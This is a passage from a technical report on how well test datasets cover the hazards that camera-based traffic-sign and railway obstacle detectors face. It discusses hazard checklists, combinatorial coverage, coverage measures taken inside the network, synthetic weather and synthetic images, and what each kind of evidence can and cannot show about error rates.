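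The results on KITTI were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances worked poorly on many of the same things as the cameras, such as reflections and very dark surfaces. It gave a distance for 46 percent of pixels overall but only 37 percent in the hazard areas. A dataset can therefore contain a hazard but lack the correct distances needed to score results on it.

Analysts in the first study interpreted the generic entries differently, which was a weakness. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017) had the experts agree on one precise wording per entry before anyone looked at the data, which left 117 entries for stereo vision. An example counted only if the affected area was large enough to matter (the suggested minimum is 1/64 of the image) and had valid reference data. At least two people analysed each dataset.

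| Datasets | Content | Hazards found, of 117 |
|---|---|---|
| HCI Training | Difficult road scenes | 16 |
| Freiburg | Computer-generated road and film scenes | 16 |
| Sintel | Scenes from an animated film | 16 |
| KITTI (two versions) | Road scenes | 14 |
| Middlebury (several versions) | Indoor still lifes | 14 |

The size of a dataset made little difference to how many hazards it contained. Freiburg has over 35,000 images with reference data and Sintel has about 1,000, yet they contained the same number of hazards, though the analysts skipped one very chaotic part of Freiburg. All the datasets together contained 48 of the 117 hazards, and 50 appeared in none of them. The other 19 presumably appeared only in disputed or unusable form. The missing hazards included a cracked lens, dried mud on the lens, a camera out of focus, and a cloud of pollen or small leaves. Most of these will eventually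 affect a camera on a car or train.

KITTI covered 26 percent of the hazards on the 2015 list and 12 percent of those on the 2017 list. The 2017 analysis used a shorter list and stricter rules, so the drop doesn't mean that KITTI got worse. That analysis even included a newer version of the dataset. A claim that a dataset covers 70 percent of hazards therefore means little without the list and the rule for counting an example.

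Nobody seems to have published a similar check of GTSRB or RailSem19. The 1/64 rule would also need changing for these datasets, because it describes an area one-eighth of the picture's width and height, which is far larger than most distant signs or people.

### WildDash

In 2018 Zendel's team turned the checklist into *WildDash*, a new dataset for segmenting road scenes. Real footage didn't supply enough images to give each hazard its own test group. The cause of an effect is also often unclear from a picture, since blur can come from motion or poor focus. The team therefore merged the relevant entries into ten groups, including blur, overexposure, underexposure, particles in the air, and smudges or reflections on the windscreen.

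The WildDash benchmark began with about 1,800 frames from many countries, taken from YouTube dashcam videos of scenes with at least one hazard. Each frame was rated for every hazard group as absent, mild or severe. The final selection has 70 public images for validation and 156 test images with hidden labels. Fifteen of the test images are negative cases, such as an aquarium, an anthill, or a black picture with an error message, on which a program ought to fail and report the failure. For an upside-down street, the scoring accepts either the correct labels or "invalid".

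A network trained on Cityscapes, which shows mostly German streets, had a mean IoU of 63.8 percent on Cityscapes and 15.4 percent on the WildDash test. One trained on the more varied images of Mapillary Vistas fell from 52.3 to 29.8 percent. These drops combine the effects of hazards, unfamiliar countries and unfamiliar cameras. To isolate the effect of a single hazard, Zendel compared the Mapillary network's scores on images where that hazard was absent, mild or severe.

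| Hazard group | Absent | Mild | Severe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 47 percent |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 34 percent |
| Own bonnet in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 32 percent |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 17 percent |
| Unusual road covering | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 8 percent |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 5 percent |
| Particles (fog, rain, snow) | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 3 percent |

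The loss in the last column fits a formula that WildDash gives on its website, apart from the sign:

loss = 1 − min(mild, severe) / max(absent, mild)

This loss can never be negative, because the mild score appears in both the minimum and the maximum. Random differences between small groups of images will therefore look like losses even when a hazard has no effect. The network did better on roads with a severe unusual covering than on roads without one, yet the formula gives a loss of 8 percent. For overexposure, the score falls steadily from absent to mild to severe, so a real effect is much more likely.

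The small loss for particles is also doubtful. Zendel attributes the mixed results to grouping fog and heavy rain with light snowfall, and planned to split the group. On the current WildDash leaderboard, three newer models lose 22 to 42 percent to particles and only 7 to 15 percent to overexposure, nearly the reverse of 2018. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the score are different and the test images probably are too. But a developer who used the 2018 table to decide which weather images to collect would have given fog a low priority.

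### Combinations of conditions

A checklist treats hazards one at a time, so it can miss a program that copes with rain and with darkness but fails on a rainy night. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, addresses this. A tester lists the attributes of the operational design domain (ODD) and the values each can take, then counts how many combinations of values the test set contains. There are soon too many full combinations to test, so testers often settle for covering all pairs of values.

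Suppose a sign can appear in dry weather or rain, by day or at night, and in full view or partly hidden. That makes eight full combinations, but four pictures are enough to contain every pair:

| Picture | Weather | Light | View of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Full |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Partly hidden |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Partly hidden |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Full |

This set covers every pair of conditions but lacks a partly hidden sign on a rainy night, which is probably the hardest of the eight cases. The omission matters if some failures occur only when all three conditions combine. Studies of software for spacecraft and medical devices found that most faults involve only one or two conditions. A neural network may be different, because several mild disturbances can add up until a sign becomes illegible.

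A more realistic grid might have four kinds of weather (dry, rain, snow, fog), four of light (day, low sun, dusk, night), three degrees of occlusion and the 43 sign classes of GTSRB, which makes 4 × 4 × 3 × 43 = 2,064 cells. The 421 signs in the GTSRB test could fill at most about a fifth of them. The night cells, a quarter of the grid, are empty because GTSRB contains only daytime footage.

| Goal | Combinations to cover | Fewest signs needed |
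|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 513 | 172 |
| Every triple of values | 1,768 | 688 |
| Every full combination | 2,064 | 2,064 |

Adding four more attributes of three values each, such as the type of road and the age of the sign, would multiply the number of cells by 81, to 167,184. The main appeal of pairwise testing is that 172 well-chosen signs would still cover every pair, because one picture contains many pairs. But those 172 signs would fill only about one cell in a thousand.

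Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, applied combinatorial testing to a simulated child who walks into the road at a junction. Their ten attributes included the time of day, fog, the state of the road, and the contrast between the person and the background. These attributes give 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 after the researchers excluded impossible or irrelevant ones, for instance by assuming that a wet or icy road always reflects. Using a free software tool, they found 21 test cases that contain all 321 possible pairs of attribute values. At least 20 are necessary, because each of the five road states must be paired with each of the four periods of the day. Covering all triples required 73 cases, and covering all sets of four required 210.

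The eight existing scenarios already contained 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5 percent), and the tool proposed 15 more scenarios to cover the rest. The method is useful in practice because a camera crew or simulation team can use each proposal to decide what to produce next.

Gladisch and colleagues also drew test cases at random to imitate driving without a plan. On average, 21 random cases missed about 28 pairs and 50 missed about three. Even 100 cases sometimes missed one or two. Real driving would miss more, because the random draw made snow and ice as likely as a dry road, whereas a German test car may go months without either.

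The method can only count combinations of attributes that somebody has listed. A grid built on the GTSRB classes would leave out the 27 classes that its makers dropped, and could still show full coverage. The values are also coarse: "Rain: yes" includes both drizzle and a cloudburst, so one picture of drizzle counts as coverage of both.

Testing combinations of image changes, such as blur and brightness, takes even more computation. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) point out that a single robustness test, which checks whether small changes to an image alter the network's output, can take thousands of runs of the network. They find that existing tools cannot systematically explore combinations of such changes.

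### Taxonomies of unusual scenes

Hazard lists mostly cover conditions that degrade the image, but an unusual object that is clearly visible, such as a sofa on the motorway, can be just as dangerous. Researchers often call such scenes corner cases or anomalies, but they don't agree on what the terms mean. Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, surveyed 78 datasets and found that researchers working on single images usually mean objects of an unknown class, while those working on video usually mean abnormal movement.

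One taxonomy separates things that are abnormal from things that are normal but matter for the current manoeuvre, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. Something can be abnormal because of its position, type, movement, appearance or state, or because of the event it is part of. A fallen tree across the road is abnormal because of its position, since vegetation is a familiar class. A test set of unfamiliar objects would therefore not necessarily test whether a program detects the tree. The same probably holds for rail, where a car that is harmless on the road beside the line becomes an obstacle on a level crossing.

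The taxonomy helps to find kinds of scene that a test set lacks entirely, but it does not specify how many variants of each kind a test needs. It also comes largely from existing research. Huang and colleagues began with thirteen perspectives and dropped two because too few studies supported them. That is reasonable in a survey, but anyone who uses the taxonomy to look for gaps in test data will miss those that researchers have also neglected.

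### Measures inside the network

Some researchers try to do without lists and look at how the network reacts to the test images. Neuron coverage is the simplest such measure. A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, that each output a number for every image. The tester sets a threshold, runs all the test images, and counts the neurons whose output exceeds it at least once. If 700 of 1,000 neurons do, coverage is 70 percent. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may hide a fault.

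The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak because a neuron, unlike a line of code, has no fixed job. One neuron may respond to red rims, tail lights and autumn leaves, so a picture of leaves can "cover" it without showing how the network handles a sign. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the measure by altering images to raise it. The sets with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer errors, looked less natural, and pushed the network's answers towards certain classes. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. The evidence is less direct for comparing sets of real photographs, but there seems to be little reason to trust the measure there either.

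Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept much of this criticism and propose measuring how the outputs of a layer vary together over the test set. They report that this measure rises with the diversity of the test images. Diversity is useful, but a test set can include many different billboards and shop fronts without including any images of fog.

Other measures compare each test image with the training images. The network's internal outputs for an image form a list of numbers, called its features, and the distance between two images' features measures how differently the network represents them. An image whose features are far from those of every training image is "surprising". A tester can divide the range of surprise into bands and check that the test set has images in each.

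This measure can reveal conditions that nobody thought to put on a checklist. But many surprising images are harmless, and the measure misses some dangerous ones. If a network cannot tell a crouching track worker from a bush, its features for the two will be close together, and the worker will score as no more surprising than ordinary vegetation. The measure is therefore least reliable for errors caused by the network's failure to distinguish one object from another.

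Dola, McDaniel and colleagues combine this approach with combinatorial testing in *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*. They use a generative model, a program that produces pictures from a short list of numbers, and cover combinations of those numbers instead of named conditions. Because the model is separate from the network under test, it does not share all of that network's blind spots. However, a model trained only on daylight pictures is unlikely to produce a convincing night scene.

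### Glare in the sky

A dataset devoted to one hazard may not test it in the way its name suggests. GLARE is a collection of traffic-sign images taken in sun glare, but Huang and colleagues found that the glare is mostly in the sky and seldom on the signs. A tester who relied on the dataset's name would tick glare off the checklist after testing few signs with glare on them.

GLARE may still be a good test of how a program handles signs left dark when a bright sky makes the camera shorten its exposure, and signs that are hard to read because the sun is low behind them. These are different checklist entries from glare spots, and a program that handles them well could still misread a digit under a glare spot.

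Tags for whole images can easily mislead about whether a condition affects the sign. In WildDash, a hazard counts as severe if it clearly affects large parts of the picture or the appearance of people or vehicles. A frame with a washed-out sky and a legible sign can therefore count as severe overexposure. For sign reading, the tag would have to describe the sign itself, for example by the contrast between its digits and their background. The labels must also record the condition, and RailSem19's labels mostly don't record plants between the rails.

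Huang and colleagues classify each dataset by what its images and labels support, regardless of the task its makers claim for it. This can expand a dataset's uses as well as reduce them. LostAndFound, for example, was presented as a dataset for detecting small obstacles, but it can also test how a program handles unknown objects, because its labels mark the obstacles pixel by pixel and its test images include nine objects that do not appear in training.

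### Automatic tagging

Few public datasets come with tags for weather, light and occlusion. WildDash advertises "difficult weather / lighting" in RailSem19 but doesn't say how many images show either. Tagging images by hand for dozens of conditions would take a long time, so researchers have begun to automate it. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) describes experimental classifiers that pick out frames with visual hazards from raw video. These classifiers helped to build WildDash 2, a dataset of more than 5,000 scenes.

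Vision-language models, which relate pictures to words, let a tester add a new condition just by naming it. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* presents a workflow that uses these models to tag images, then searches combinations of tags for groups of images on which a network performs badly. Its test data include RailSem19, Cityscapes and the road dataset BDD100K. The workflow also corrects for wrong tags, which is necessary because tagging errors distort the results most when a condition is rare.

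Suppose 85 of the 8,500 images in a rail dataset show snow. A tagger that recognises 95 percent of snowy images and wrongly tags 5 percent of the others would find 81 of the 85, along with 421 images without snow. Only 16 percent of the tagged images would actually show snow. If a detector missed 40 percent of people in snow and 10 percent otherwise, and each image had the same number of people, its miss rate in the tagged group would be about 15 percent, which would almost completely obscure its weakness in snow. A person could remove the false tags by checking the 502 tagged images instead of all 8,500, but this would not recover the four snowy images that the tagger missed.

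Once tags show which conditions a dataset lacks, images of those conditions have to be added. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) start from the system's written requirements, identify conditions missing from the data, and generate artificial images of them. This is much quicker and safer than waiting to record a real event, such as a child running into the road in fog. But the artificial images fill the gap only if the network reacts to them as it would to real ones, and finding that out takes experiments.

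### Completeness

No one can show that a hazard list is complete. The CV-HAZOP list grew by more than half between 2015 and 2023, and its makers never considered it final because they expected to add hazards discovered in testing and operation. Zendel concludes that test data can never fully match the open world in which such systems work. Even a test set that covers 100 percent of a list provides no evidence about the hazards nobody has thought of, which are the ones that matter most here.

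Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 60 hazards, the other lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so its 50 are probably about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of about 100. The teams have listed 80 between them, so about 20 are still missing. This assumes that every hazard is equally easy to think of, but experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher than 20.

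In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to cover every situation a system could meet, and suggest instead choosing test data by the defects a component might have. A sign reader, for example, might rely on the colour of the rim and ignore the digits. A tester would then look for images of signs with faded rims, and of different speed limits with identical rims. A list of possible defects is shorter than a list of everything that can happen on a road, but it is no more certain to be complete, because nobody has a full account of how neural networks fail.

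### Enough images of each condition

One picture of a condition is enough to tick it off a checklist or fill a cell in a grid, but a single correct answer is very weak evidence that a system handles the condition reliably. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues acknowledge that one image per hazard gives useful insights but no representative statistics. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent requires 299 different signs without a failure. Doing this for all 2,064 cells in the grid above would require about 617,000 signs in total. Collecting them at the GTSRB car's rate would take over 2,500 hours of driving, even if every combination turned up equally often.

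Merging conditions, as WildDash did with fog and light snow, gives larger groups but mixes different things. Grading a condition by severity can require fewer test images. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues suggest test images in which a hazard gradually gets worse, to find the point where a program fails. If a detector finds a person at 300 metres in thickening fog until visibility drops to 400 metres, the tester can reasonably expect it to work in thinner fog too, and can concentrate on images near the point of failure. This assumes that detection always gets harder as the condition gets more severe, which is plausible for fog but less so for low light, since dusk can be harder than a well-lit street at night.

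A test set with enough images of every rare condition includes those conditions more often than they occur in normal operation, so its average score can overstate the error rate. Suppose a program misreads 0.1 percent of signs in clear weather and 5 percent in fog. It would misread 2.55 percent on a test set that is half fog, but about 0.35 percent on the road if fog makes up 5 percent of operation. The tester has to report the error rate for each condition separately and weight the rates by how often the conditions occur, using records from the roads or lines where the system will run.

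## Experiments with degraded, unfamiliar and synthetic images

A tester can measure how rain affects a sign-recognition program by adding artificial rain to pictures the program has already classified and comparing its scores on the two sets. The pictures are otherwise identical, so any difference must come from the added rain. Ordinary road footage rarely allows this comparison, because a rainy picture usually also shows a different sign in different light. Researchers also test programs on signs from countries left out of the training data and on computer-generated pictures.

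### Rain, haze and dirt added to real signs

In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used visual effects software to add twelve disturbances to video of 14 types of sign filmed in Belgium. The disturbances include rain, snow, haze, blur, overexposure and dirt on the lens, each at five levels. The 200,040 test pictures consist of 60 altered versions of each of 3,334 originals. All the video comes from four recordings, which the team cut into 49 clips before splitting them into training and test data. The set is therefore much better for comparing disturbances than for estimating how a program handles signs in general.

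The researchers tested seven simple classifiers, including a small neural network. Severe blur and overexposure lowered the accuracy of each by at least 27 percent. Faulty video decoding, which shifts parts of the picture, lowered it by at least 30 percent even at the mildest level. Darkening reduced accuracy by only a few percent, because every classifier first evened out the brightness of its input. This result is a doubtful guide to driving at night, when the camera records more noise and headlights reflect off the sign. More dirt on the lens did not always lower accuracy, since the added dirt often didn't cover the sign.

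In the same experiment, adding disturbed pictures from a driving simulator to the training data raised accuracy in 72 of 84 combinations of program and disturbance. Most programs also got better at reading signs in haze, although none of the added pictures had haze. The researchers think this is because haze resembles blur and overexposure, which were in the training data.

A companion dataset tests detection in full street images. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) used it in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* to examine two of the best programs from a student competition described in *Traffic Signs in the Wild* (2018). Severe disturbances cut precision by 29 percent on average and recall by 68 percent, so the programs' main problem was failing to detect signs.

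The team set the five levels by eye, so nobody can convert "level 3 rain" into millimetres per hour and look up how often it falls on a given road. Level 1 has no visible effect on the signs. Level 5 makes small and distant signs nearly impossible to see, so a person would also miss some of the signs that the programs missed at that level.

### Networks trained for bad weather

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the CURE-TSR pictures to compare ways of training a small network to cope with weather. Several of the methods use a generative model that has learned how weather changes a picture of a sign to add weather to the training pictures, either at random or in whatever form the network handles worst. The table shows accuracy in the heaviest rain, averaged over five training runs.

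| Training pictures | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Clean only | 57.9 |
| Clean, plus AugMix | 29.7 |
| Clean, plus random strong rain | 59.2 |
| Clean, plus random mild rain | 66.1 |
| Clean, plus the most confusing strong rain | 62.8 |
| Clean, plus the most confusing mild rain | 70.2 |

AugMix is a widely used method that mixes several simple alterations of each picture to make a network more robust. Here it roughly halved the accuracy, though the researchers had replaced part of its usual training procedure, which may explain some of the loss. In the heaviest rain, training on mild rain worked better than training on strong rain. In snow, training on the strong version worked better, by 2 to 3 points at the highest level for some methods. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that helps with one disturbance will help with another. The generative model probably learned from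 the same kind of artificial rain that the test used, so the gains in real rain could be smaller.

The researchers also measured calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For the AugMix network in the heaviest rain, the gap was 54.6 percentage points. The network got only 30 percent of the signs right, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84 percent. Calibration matters for any system that discards low-confidence images and waits for a better one, because such a system will keep images that the network confidently misreads.

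*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a test that uses real differences in brightness, with pictures from the ten largest GTSRB classes split into a dark group and a bright group. Ordinary networks, apparently trained on the dark pictures, classified only about 50 percent of the bright ones correctly, and networks trained with a generative model of brightness did 10 to 20 percent better. The thesis describes the dark pictures as taken at night, but the GTSRB team recorded only in daylight, so they must show underexposed or shaded signs. The test shows that brightness alone can cause many errors in a network whose training set is too narrow, but it does not measure how well networks read signs at night.

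### Artificial and real bad weather

Whether artificial weather predicts performance in real weather depends partly on how the researchers make it. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds fog to driving images with this formula:

I′ = (1 − α)I + 255αM

I is the original brightness of a pixel, M is a cloudy pattern with values from 0 to 1, and α is the opacity of the fog, which varies between images from 0.4 to 0.8. The formula has no term for distance, so the artificial fog makes near objects harder to see than real fog would, and distant objects easier. With α at 0.6, every object keeps about 40 percent of its contrast at any distance. In real fog with a visibility of 400 metres, a person 5 metres away keeps about 96 percent of their contrast and a person 300 metres away about 11 percent. These figures use the usual definition of visibility, which is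 the distance at which 5 percent of contrast remains.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes street scenes and tested them on two sets of images. One set was Cityscapes images with 15 artificial disturbances of medium strength, and the other was ACDC, which contains real street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. They calculated how closely the networks' scores on the two sets correlated.

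| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial brightness changes were a poor match for night because an even change in brightness does not reproduce headlights, reflections and dark surroundings.

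Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial disturbances can replace real images for testing robustness. That is reasonable for choosing between networks, but a safety claim depends on the scores on real images, and a correlation shows only that networks which do well on one test tend to do well on the other. If four networks score 60, 55, 50 and 45 on artificial snow and 30, 25, 20 and 15 on real snow, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the artificial test overstates every score by 30 points.

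*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for snow, fog and brightness, but its analysis seems to be largely the same, so it adds little independent support. Earlier work on general photographs also gave mixed results. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that brightness and some kinds of blur were among the better predictors of how networks would perform on new datasets. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of disturbances predict real robustness much better than others. Brightness predicted robustness fairly well for one real change but poorly for another, so a tester would have to check each disturbance against the real condition it is supposed to represent.

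### Signs from a country left out of training

Real pictures from an unfamiliar place avoid the problem of artificial weather. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* merges many existing sign collections into TS-1M, a dataset of about 1.27 million pictures in 454 classes. Its makers created about 293,000 of these pictures by rotating, recolouring or blurring others.

To test how well networks transfer to GTSRB, the researchers removed all GTSRB pictures from the training data, along with all pictures from the same region in the other collections. They trained each network on the rest and tested it on GTSRB. They repeated this for eight other national datasets, but for the worldwide Mapillary set they removed only Mapillary's own pictures. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the 19 networks, and the range over all 19. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are ordinary image classifiers,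 and CLIP is a vision-language model that learned from pictures with captions.

| Held-out signs | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 90.1 to 95.0 |
| Poland | 84.6 | 86.2 | 97.2 | 84.6 to 97.2 |
| Slovenia | 85.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 83.4 to 94.4 |
| United States | 90.7 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 88.2 to 95.5 |
| Worldwide (Mapillary) | 85.0 | 87.1 | 90.6 | 81.0 to 90.6 |

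ResNet50 was slightly better than CLIP on German signs and almost 13 points worse on Polish ones. A manufacturer who chose between them using GTSRB would have picked the worse model for Poland. CLIP's advantage may not be entirely due to better generalisation, because the researchers removed Polish signs only from their own training data. CLIP had already been trained on a huge collection of web images that may well have included some.

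The missing German pictures may not fully explain the gap between the 90 to 95 percent on held-out GTSRB and the committee's 99.46 percent. The committee chose between 43 classes, while these networks chose between 454 and so had many more ways to be wrong. ResNet50 did better on the held-out German signs than on the ordinary TS-1M test, where it scored 92.6 percent with every region in its training data. A fair estimate of the effect of leaving Germany out would require training the same network with and without German signs, then testing both versions on the same pictures with the same list of classes.

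Germany is also a fairly easy country to leave out of training, because European countries share many sign designs. A network trained on Belgian and Polish speed-limit signs has already been trained on signs very similar to German ones.

### Rare classes and small pictures

The next table compares accuracy on the whole TS-1M test set with accuracy on classes that have fewer than 40 test pictures and on pictures smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

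| Test pictures | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.6 | 95.3 |
| Classes with fewer than 40 test pictures | 83.8 | 92.9 |
| Smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7 | 93.1 |

ResNet50's error rate more than doubled on the rare classes, from 7.4 to 16.2 percent, while CLIP's rose from 4.7 to 7.1 percent. The researchers put about 18 percent of each class in the test, so a rare class with 40 test pictures still has roughly 177 for training. Error rates could be much higher for signs with only a handful of training pictures. The rare-class test also contains only rare signs, so it doesn't measure how often a network misclassifies a common sign as a rare one.

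The drop on rare classes may also be too small because different frames of the same physical sign could appear in both training and test data. The TS-1M researchers kept each picture and its altered copies on the same side of the split, but they did not do this for different frames of one sign. GTSRB, one of their sources, has 30 near-identical pictures of each sign. If they split those at random, five or six would land in the test set and the rest in training. As in Vieira's experiment, such a split can make a score much too high. Recognising a particular sign would help most on rare classes, since a rare class may consist of only a few physical signs. The country tests largely avoid this problem because the researchers removed the whole source dataset.

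The vision-language models in this study, such as CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, date from 2021 to 2023. Three of them named at most 17.5 percent of the signs correctly before any training on TS-1M, but current models are far more capable and might do much better. The effect of prompt wording is probably relevant to newer models too. After training with class names alone, CLIP scored 95.5 percent, but the same network scored only 67.4 percent on the same pictures when the researchers added descriptions of the scene and the traffic rule to the list of possible answers. For such models the wording of the prompt is part of the system, so changing it after a test can invalidate the score.

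### Artificial German signs

Generated pictures of rare signs are attractive because real ones are slow to collect. To make Synset Signset Germany, which covers 211 sign classes, Sielemann and colleagues started with clean drawings of each sign, faded the colours and marked areas for dirt and stickers. A generative network trained on more than 200 worn signs turned these drawings into realistic surfaces. Rendering software then placed each sign on a pole in a three-dimensional scene, with light from 327 different surroundings, and added a tree that could cast a shadow in three quarters of the pictures. Finally, the team simulated camera faults such as motion blur, noise and wrong exposure. The dataset contains 500 pictures of each class, with every setting recorded.

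Sielemann and colleagues trained the same type of network on different sets and tested it across them to see how realistic the pictures are. They used only the 43 classes in GTSRB. CATERED is an older simulated set.

| Trained on | Accuracy on GTSRB | Accuracy on Synset |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9 | 89.4 |
| Synset | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| CATERED | 76.4 | 50.0 |

The 98.3 percent is impressive because that network was trained without any photographs of German signs. The TS-1M researchers trained the same type of network (ConvNeXt) on real signs from other countries, and it scored 94.4 percent on held-out GTSRB. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the right sign designs and a shorter list of classes can matter more than real photographs.

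The synthetic pictures are much less convincing as test data. The network trained on GTSRB got 0.1 percent of the real pictures wrong and 10.6 percent of the synthetic ones, so a synthetic test would have overstated its error rate on GTSRB roughly a hundredfold. The network trained on Synset got 0.5 percent of the synthetic pictures wrong and 1.7 percent of the real ones, so the synthetic test understated its error rate on real ones. No single correction factor could fix both results. Some of the GTSRB network's extra errors on Synset may be genuine, since Synset includes night scenes and steep angles that GTSRB mostly lacks. But the rendering software also affected that network's accuracy, which fell from 89.4 to 87.4 percent when the team rendered the same set with a simpler program.

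The simulation leaves out retroreflection, which makes signs shine back in headlights, so its night images are a poor test of how well a program recognises signs in those conditions. The team also notes that the simulated dirt does not depend on the type of sign, although on real signs it may.

Every setting is known, so the set is well suited to measuring the effect of one disturbance at a time. In a trial with motion blur, the researchers calculated a robustness level based on how often a network trained on GTSRB still gave the right answer. It fell from 0.90 without blur to 0.88 with moderate blur and 0.84 with strong blur. The researchers consider the pictures realistic enough for training but say the requirements for testing are "considerably higher", because a tester has to know how errors on synthetic pictures relate to errors on real ones.

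### Obstacles pasted onto railway lines

Real examples are even scarcer for railways, because people and rocks rarely appear on the track. In *SynRailObs*, Guo and Rambach (2025) pasted obstacles onto the rails in 10,000 frames from videos of train journeys in China, Vietnam, Italy, Switzerland and Spain. They automatically cut out people, animals, vehicles and rocks from public image sets and generated images, then used another program to match their colours and light to the background. They also pasted in random shapes with random textures, to teach detectors to react to objects of no known type.

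They trained six detectors on these pictures and tested them on real obstacles at an 80-metre test site in Chengdu, which has machines that produce rain and smog. The table gives the mean AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the strongest and weakest detectors in normal conditions.

| Detector | Normal | Rain | Fog | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-DETR | 63.7 | 53.9 | 46.8 | 34.1 |
| YOLOv5-s | 58.7 | 52.4 | 38.9 | 31.8 |

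Guo and Rambach call the results in fog and darkness unacceptable for safety-critical use and suggest that their background pictures contain too few foggy or dark scenes. Physical rain and smog make this test more realistic than software effects would, although 80 metres of smog can't show how visible an object would be several hundred metres away.

Even at this site, mean AP fell from about 70 for obstacles within 15 metres to about 40 at around 75 metres, where they were less than 20 pixels in size. A detection system on a fast train has to detect obstacles that appear far smaller than that. The way the researchers pasted obstacles into the training pictures may have contributed to the drop. Their formula for an obstacle's width appears to add at least 30 pixels at any distance, so the training pictures would contain no obstacles as small as the distant real ones.

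The paper also reports accuracies of 92.7 to 97.2 percent for whole events. An event is a 15-second video, and the detector's result is a majority vote over 150 frames. At 130 km/h, a train travels about 540 metres in that time, so these accuracies are more relevant to a fixed camera watching a stretch of line than to a moving train. They also combine missed obstacles with false alarms, so they do not give the share of obstacles missed.

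These tests show that pasted obstacles are useful for training, but not that a detector which finds a pasted person in a test picture would find a real one in the same place. The edges around a pasted person could make them easier to spot, or odd lighting could make them harder to recognise.

### Counting synthetic rare events

Suppose a railway wants to count generated pictures of people lying on the track in fog as evidence for a driverless train. It would first need real pictures of such scenes, which it could stage with actors or dummies, and a synthetic copy of each. It would then run the same detector on both sets. Similar failure rates would be encouraging but not sufficient. If the detector misses the person in ten of 100 real pictures and in ten of the 100 copies, but only two of the real pictures it fails on have copies it also fails on, the synthetic pictures give the right rate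 without reproducing the same failures. They might then give the wrong rate for another detector. Given the Synset results, the railway should probably repeat the comparison with detectors trained on different data.

The number of matched pairs also limits how strong a claim the synthetic pictures can support. The real failure rate can't be higher than the synthetic failure rate plus the share of scenes in which the detector passes the synthetic version and fails the real one. If no such case occurs in 100 independent pairs, then by the rule of three, the share could still be as high as 3 percent. A million more synthetic pictures without a failure would not lower that bound. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 pairs. If the detector also passed all 3,000 real pictures, those alone would support the claim.

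Synthetic pictures can contribute more if an assessor has good reason to believe that a match between synthetic and real pictures in one condition, such as thin fog, carries over to another, such as thick fog. That belief needs its own evidence, such as a real test that confirms a prediction made from synthetic pictures. Synthetic pictures are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a detector misses a realistic generated person, the developer can stage the same scene and check whether the detector misses a real person too, without first proving that the whole synthetic set is valid.

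Even if an artificial condition exactly matched the real one, the test would not show how often that condition occurs. A network that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had trained only on clean pictures misread 42 percent of the signs in the heaviest artificial rain. If real rain had the same effect and one sign in 1,000 appeared in rain that heavy, the rain would cause one misreading in about 2,400 signs. If one sign in 50 did, it would cause one in about 120. A manufacturer can't learn from the experiment which rate is closer to the truth, because the researchers chose how many rainy pictures to include.

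## Evidence from cars and trains in operation

Cars in service encounter rain, dirt and faded signs as often as these occur on real roads, so their measured errors do not depend on how many rainy images a researcher chose to include. Detailed public figures exist for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which determines the current speed limit, shows it to the driver, and either warns about speeding or limits the car's speed. ISA has been mandatory in new cars in the European Union since July 2024.

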